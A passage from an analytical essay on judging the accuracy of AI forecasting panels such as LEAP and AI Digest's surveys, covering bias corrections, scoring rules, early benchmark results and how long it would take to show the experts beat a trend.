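|---|---|---|---|---|
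| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 92% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 69% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 69% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 44% | 40.7% |

The adjustment would have made three of the five forecasts worse, but it would have reduced the average error on the four percentage scores from about 10 points to 8, because the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were much too low. These forecasters were unusual, though. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A panel with more conventional views might still need correcting.

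On two questions that weren't about benchmarks, the same forecasters guessed too low on one and too high on the other. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Raising the forecasts to correct for underestimated benchmark scores would have improved the revenue forecast and worsened the polling forecast.

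How large should a correction be, if a reader makes one at all? The size of the MATH miss in 2022 is no guide. The forecasters had predicted a gain of about 6 points and the actual gain was 43, but nobody should multiply every later forecast by seven. A better method is to measure the average miss, b, in standard deviations of the panel's own forecasts, and then shrink it to allow for luck:

correction = b × τ²/(τ² + s²).

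Here s is the standard error of b, and τ is the typical size of bias, in either direction, that the reader expected before seeing the results.

If the tournament's percentages are chances of a result at least this good, the experts' four misses average 0.75 standard deviations. If the four questions have a correlation of 0.6, which makes s about 0.84, and τ is 0.5, the correction is 0.2 standard deviations. This would raise the probability of a new milestone from the experts' 30% to about 37%. Superforecasters' misses average 1.4 standard deviations, so their 30% would rise to 44%. Treating the four questions as independent would raise the probabilities to 44% for experts and 57% for superforecasters, which is far too much correction because the misses share a cause.

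The correction should be smaller still if the panel has already learned from its mistakes, as Metaculus's crowd seems to have done by 2023. A reader who adjusts such a panel's forecasts will be correcting the same error twice. But when the institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most still didn't want to change their forecasts. An organiser can check whether a panel has updated by asking each panelist which recent AI results they know about and whether they have already allowed for past underestimates.

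## AI panels whose forecasts are mostly open

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest panel now forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its members in June 2025 and plans to continue roughly monthly for at least three years. LEAP had completed ten rounds, or *waves*, by July 2026, but doesn't appear to have published any accuracy scores by early October. Its organisers once mistook a predicted share of votes for a probability. For now, readers can examine how LEAP collects its forecasts and check the few that already have results.

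### Who answers, and what they see

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey, with extra prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each.

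LEAP is therefore small only in its number of resolved questions, although its 339 experts may provide no more information than a far smaller group of independent experts would. The organisers show everyone the same background information with each question, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the forecasts less independent. One of the figures shown was probably too low. A question about the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the study behind that figure implies about 4%. If the low figure pulled the forecasts down, averaging them won't have removed the bias.

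The people who took part also differ from those invited. In the first wave, 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, and the medians hardly change. But weighting only gives more influence to the laboratory employees who answered, so it can't show what those who didn't answer know about unreleased models.

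### Pooling and scoring the forecasts

For most quantities, each member gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The organisers fit a smooth curve to these three numbers, using a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then take a weighted average of everyone's curves. The variance of this pooled distribution has two parts:

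pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them accounts for the other 47%. A typical expert's distribution therefore has a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the experts' means have a standard deviation of about 15.

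An evaluator has to decide which aggregate to test. The median expert's central forecast for work hours is 18%. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, but the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%. A result of 32% would be inside the pooled range but outside the range between those medians. The pooled range is also a poor test of the experts' calibration because pooling calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one, as Murphy and colleagues note. The pooled range tends to be too wide because it adds the experts' disagreements to ranges that already allow for each expert being wrong.

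LEAP scores the percentiles with the *pinball loss*. If q is a forecast of the percentile τ (0.75 for the 75th) and x is the result, then

loss = τ(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x is below it.

A 75th percentile forecast that is 10 points too low has a loss of 7.5, while one that is 10 points too high has a loss of 2.5. Raising q slightly lowers the loss by τ per point if the result is above q and raises it by 1 − τ per point if the result is below. The expected decrease and increase balance when the result has probability τ of falling below q, so forecasters do best by reporting the percentiles they believe. Averaging this loss over every percentile and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score.

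The organisers settle questions with published data when possible. Otherwise, they plan to ask the panel to estimate the true value on the resolution date, which again leaves the panel judging its own predictions.

### Two results that came early

In late 2025, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

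The score came from only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. When the survey began, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. So GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that some AI system could solve by only two.

Luck matters a lot on a test this short. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 39%. The site also changes its problems, and the institute says the final answer can't be below 33% even if models do worse on later sets. A good forecast of the *best* score should therefore be higher than a good forecast of a leading model's typical score, and some experts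 may not have allowed for this.

The median of 14% was 19 points too low, but a no-change forecast of one problem in 15 would have been 27 points too low. The median forecast for 2030 is harder to defend, because AI reached it five years early.

The other early result concerns the *80% time horizon*, a measure published by the organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when LEAP's eighth wave opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

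That passed the public's median but not the experts'. Still, in 18 days it supplied 1.6 of the 1.9 extra hours that the experts expected by December. Anyone who answered in the survey's last three days could have known about it, so an evaluator should score those answers separately.

### Does passing a median early show a bad forecast?

A good median forecast is too low half the time. If the forecast is for a record that can only rise, the record may pass a low median long before the deadline, but a median that is too high can't be proved wrong until the last day. Early checks on records therefore have the same bias as the Olympiad question and make even a calibrated panel look too cautious.

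Progress in AI also comes in jumps. Suppose one new model would provide most of the growth in METR's record between April 20 and the end of the year, and was equally likely to appear on any day in that period. It would have had a 7% chance of appearing within the first 18 days. Appearing that early would be unusual, but not unusual enough to discredit the forecast.

The upper percentiles are more informative. A score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was unremarkable if the median expert's 75th percentile was 35%, but a clear miss if that percentile was 18%. Even a calibrated panel should see results above its 75th percentile a quarter of the time, or about five times in twenty independent questions. Rejecting calibration at the 5% level would take at least nine.

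How well the experts appear to have forecast METR's record also depends heavily on the baseline. The record is already closer to their forecast of 3.4 hours than to a no-change forecast of 1.5 hours, so they will beat that baseline unless METR revises its figures downwards. But a trend that doubles every seven months also gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, so it will score the same as the experts whatever the result. A trend that doubles every four months gives 6.4 hours, and the experts will be closer only if the record finishes the year below 4.9.

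A question in the eighth wave, about when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, is a better test of the experts against a trend. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. If the record were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. For it to take until mid-2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years. This question could show whether the experts or the trend were more accurate while LEAP is still running, but it would provide only one outcome.

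### Polling the people who run the test

An informal poll of 10 to 12 METR staff about their own benchmark is a very small panel, but its members know more about the question than almost anyone else. They may know which models METR is testing, how unpublished runs have gone and which tasks METR will add next.

Suppose somebody had polled METR's staff a few days before the Mythos result came out. Those who had already seen the result could have predicted a record of about three hours with near certainty. Readers would have learned more from their answers than from the median forecast of 339 outside experts. But these staff would have been disclosing a result they already knew, so their accuracy wouldn't show that they could forecast the following year's record.

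The staff are also likely to think alike, because they work together and study the same data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten or twelve of them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. A reader should treat the poll as one well-informed opinion and give little weight to how closely the staff agree.

METR's staff also influence the measurement they are forecasting, which is a more unusual problem. They decide which models to test, which tasks to include and when to publish, and a result published on January 2 might not count towards a forecast for December 31. These choices can make a forecast come true without any dishonesty. For example, a team that expects long time horizons has good reason to build longer tasks, and it can't measure a long time horizon without them.

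It would help to fix the tasks and the method at the time of the poll, and to have an outsider determine the answer. The staff could also list the unpublished results they have seen. Giving the same results to a few outside forecasters would show whether the staff have better judgment or only earlier access to results.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a similar double role, because it runs both LEAP and ForecastBench. LEAP's fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the institute's summary wrongly made superforecasters sound bullish about this, and that the full report gives a very different impression. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity, but that doesn't settle the question,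 which requires AI to beat superforecasters.

### AI Digest's one-year forecasts

AI Digest's yearly surveys cover only the year ahead, so their forecasts can be checked without a long wait. In Epoch AI's results for the 2025 survey, the median forecast missed the four benchmarks scored as percentages by an average of about 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. The median was also much closer than the no-change forecast on the fifth benchmark, RE-Bench.

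The forecasters therefore knew roughly how fast AI would improve, or at least that it would improve a lot. One survey can't show whether their forecasts were better than extrapolating a trend line. If the five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, they count as only 2.3 independent questions. It would take about 16 such surveys to reach the 37 independent questions needed to distinguish a correct 70% forecast from a coin flip.

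Because each yearly survey begins after the last one has resolved, an evaluator can at least see whether forecasters learn from their mistakes.

### When the test changes before the answer arrives

AI benchmarks often stop being useful before the forecasts about them can be scored. In LEAP's first wave, experts forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The median expert predicted 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts predicted at least 90%, which the institute counts as *saturation*. Once models saturate a test, developers have less reason to run it, and small differences between high scores may reflect mistakes in the problems.

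The institute wrote rules in advance for resolving the FrontierMath forecasts. If nobody has reported a score in the year before a resolution date, it will settle the answer with at least three outside experts. If the problems change, it will try to pay for tests of the leading models on the April 2025 version. It may also adjust or disqualify a score if the problems have leaked into a model's training data.

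Using the original version keeps the question the same for everyone, but it also keeps any errors in the answer key. Suppose a tenth of the original answers were wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would score about 90% on the original version and 100% on a corrected one. A forecast of 98% would then look too optimistic if judged on the original version, but almost exactly right on the corrected one.

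The current best score on a benchmark can depend on whose results count. AI Digest used 24% as the starting score on FrontierMath for 2025, while LEAP told its members that the best score as of April that year was 19%, according to Epoch AI, which developed the test. A forecaster who misses by five points may only have been thinking of a different source.

Strict criteria for policy questions can exclude closely related events. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on June 12, two days after the survey ended, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so someone who correctly expected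 governments to step in soon gets no credit. Strict criteria are still worth having, but they make the result of any single question a noisy measure of who understood events better.

The same wave introduced forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts. Even once the 2026 figure is known, nobody will know until 2030 which forecast to score against it, and the other will never be scored.

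### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

No benchmark result directly tests a forecast about artificial general intelligence. LEAP defines it as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the likely date if they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median date of 2050.

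It would be easy to misread this as a 50% chance by 2050. The date assumes that the event happens before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is closer to half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' 75th percentile for the date is 2065, which suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such dates. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers were learning from recent progress or following an old habit of placing artificial general intelligence 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's date of 2050 was 24 years away when the experts gave it. Repeating the question could help, because a forecast that stays 24 years away whatever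 happens is probably a habit. But a drift of two or three years would be hard to notice, because the experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065.

We learn very little about who is right by waiting a few years. Suppose one expert thinks artificial general intelligence has a 2% chance of arriving each year and another thinks it has a 10% chance. If three years pass without it, the evidence favors the first expert by only 1.3 to 1.

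LEAP's organisers plan to look again for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs, which the 2022 tournament didn't find. Murphy and colleagues ran an early version of this test with 832 members of LEAP's public sample who had already answered 24 short-run questions on topics such as temperatures and share prices. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups didn't differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts, while the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Skill at predicting next month's share prices may not help with forecasting AI, so LEAP's own short-run questions about AI should provide a more relevant test.

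### When one wave could show something

The fourth wave, from late 2025, is one of the easiest to evaluate because it included several questions about 2026. The table lists the five that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in its summary and gives the most obvious cause of each result.

| Question | Resolution dates | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems | 2026, 2030 | ability of new models |
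| Share of new hires at large technology companies with little experience | 2026, 2030, 2040 | hiring |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | 2026, 2030, 2040 | AI investment |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers | 2026, 2027, 2030 | AI investment |
| Year when three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | when it happens | AI investment and ability of new models |

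Four outcomes are due for 2026, one for 2027, four for 2030 and two for 2040. (The median expert gives the last question a 5% chance of resolving by the end of 2027.) So nine dated outcomes should be known after 2030, but they come from only four quantities measured at different times, and two of those quantities depend heavily on investment in AI.

The four outcomes for 2026 fall into three groups. Even if the experts beat a trend baseline in all three, counting wins would give a p-value no lower than 0.125. Hiring may not distinguish the experts' forecasts from the baseline, because the median expert expects the share of inexperienced hires to stay close to its current 7%, and the baseline may also be 7%.

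This wave alone therefore can't distinguish the experts' accuracy from a trend's, even after 2030. Combining it with other waves would help. An evaluator could combine gigawatts, dollars and test scores by counting how often the experts' median is closer to the result than the trend is, although this ignores how much closer it is. If the median is closer on 70% of quantities, a test with 80% power needs 37 independent outcomes. If LEAP ran ten waves a year and each produced four outcomes annually, the time needed would depend mainly on how strongly one year's results are correlated.

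| Correlation between wins in the same year | 40 outcomes count as | Years needed | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | end of 2026 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 5 | end of 2030 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 12 | end of 2037 |

These dates assume that different years are independent, which is optimistic if an AI boom or slump lasts for several years. Forty outcomes a year is also generous. Most questions in the tenth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises, were about 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2100, and many of the forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses. But the wait would be shorter if the experts were above the trend on some questions and below it on others.

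The end of 2030 seems a reasonable guess for when LEAP could show that its experts beat a trend forecast, if they do and their lead is fairly large. The organisers could bring that date forward by adding two or three one-year questions whose outcomes have different causes to every wave, and publishing the trend forecast for each question on the day the survey opens.
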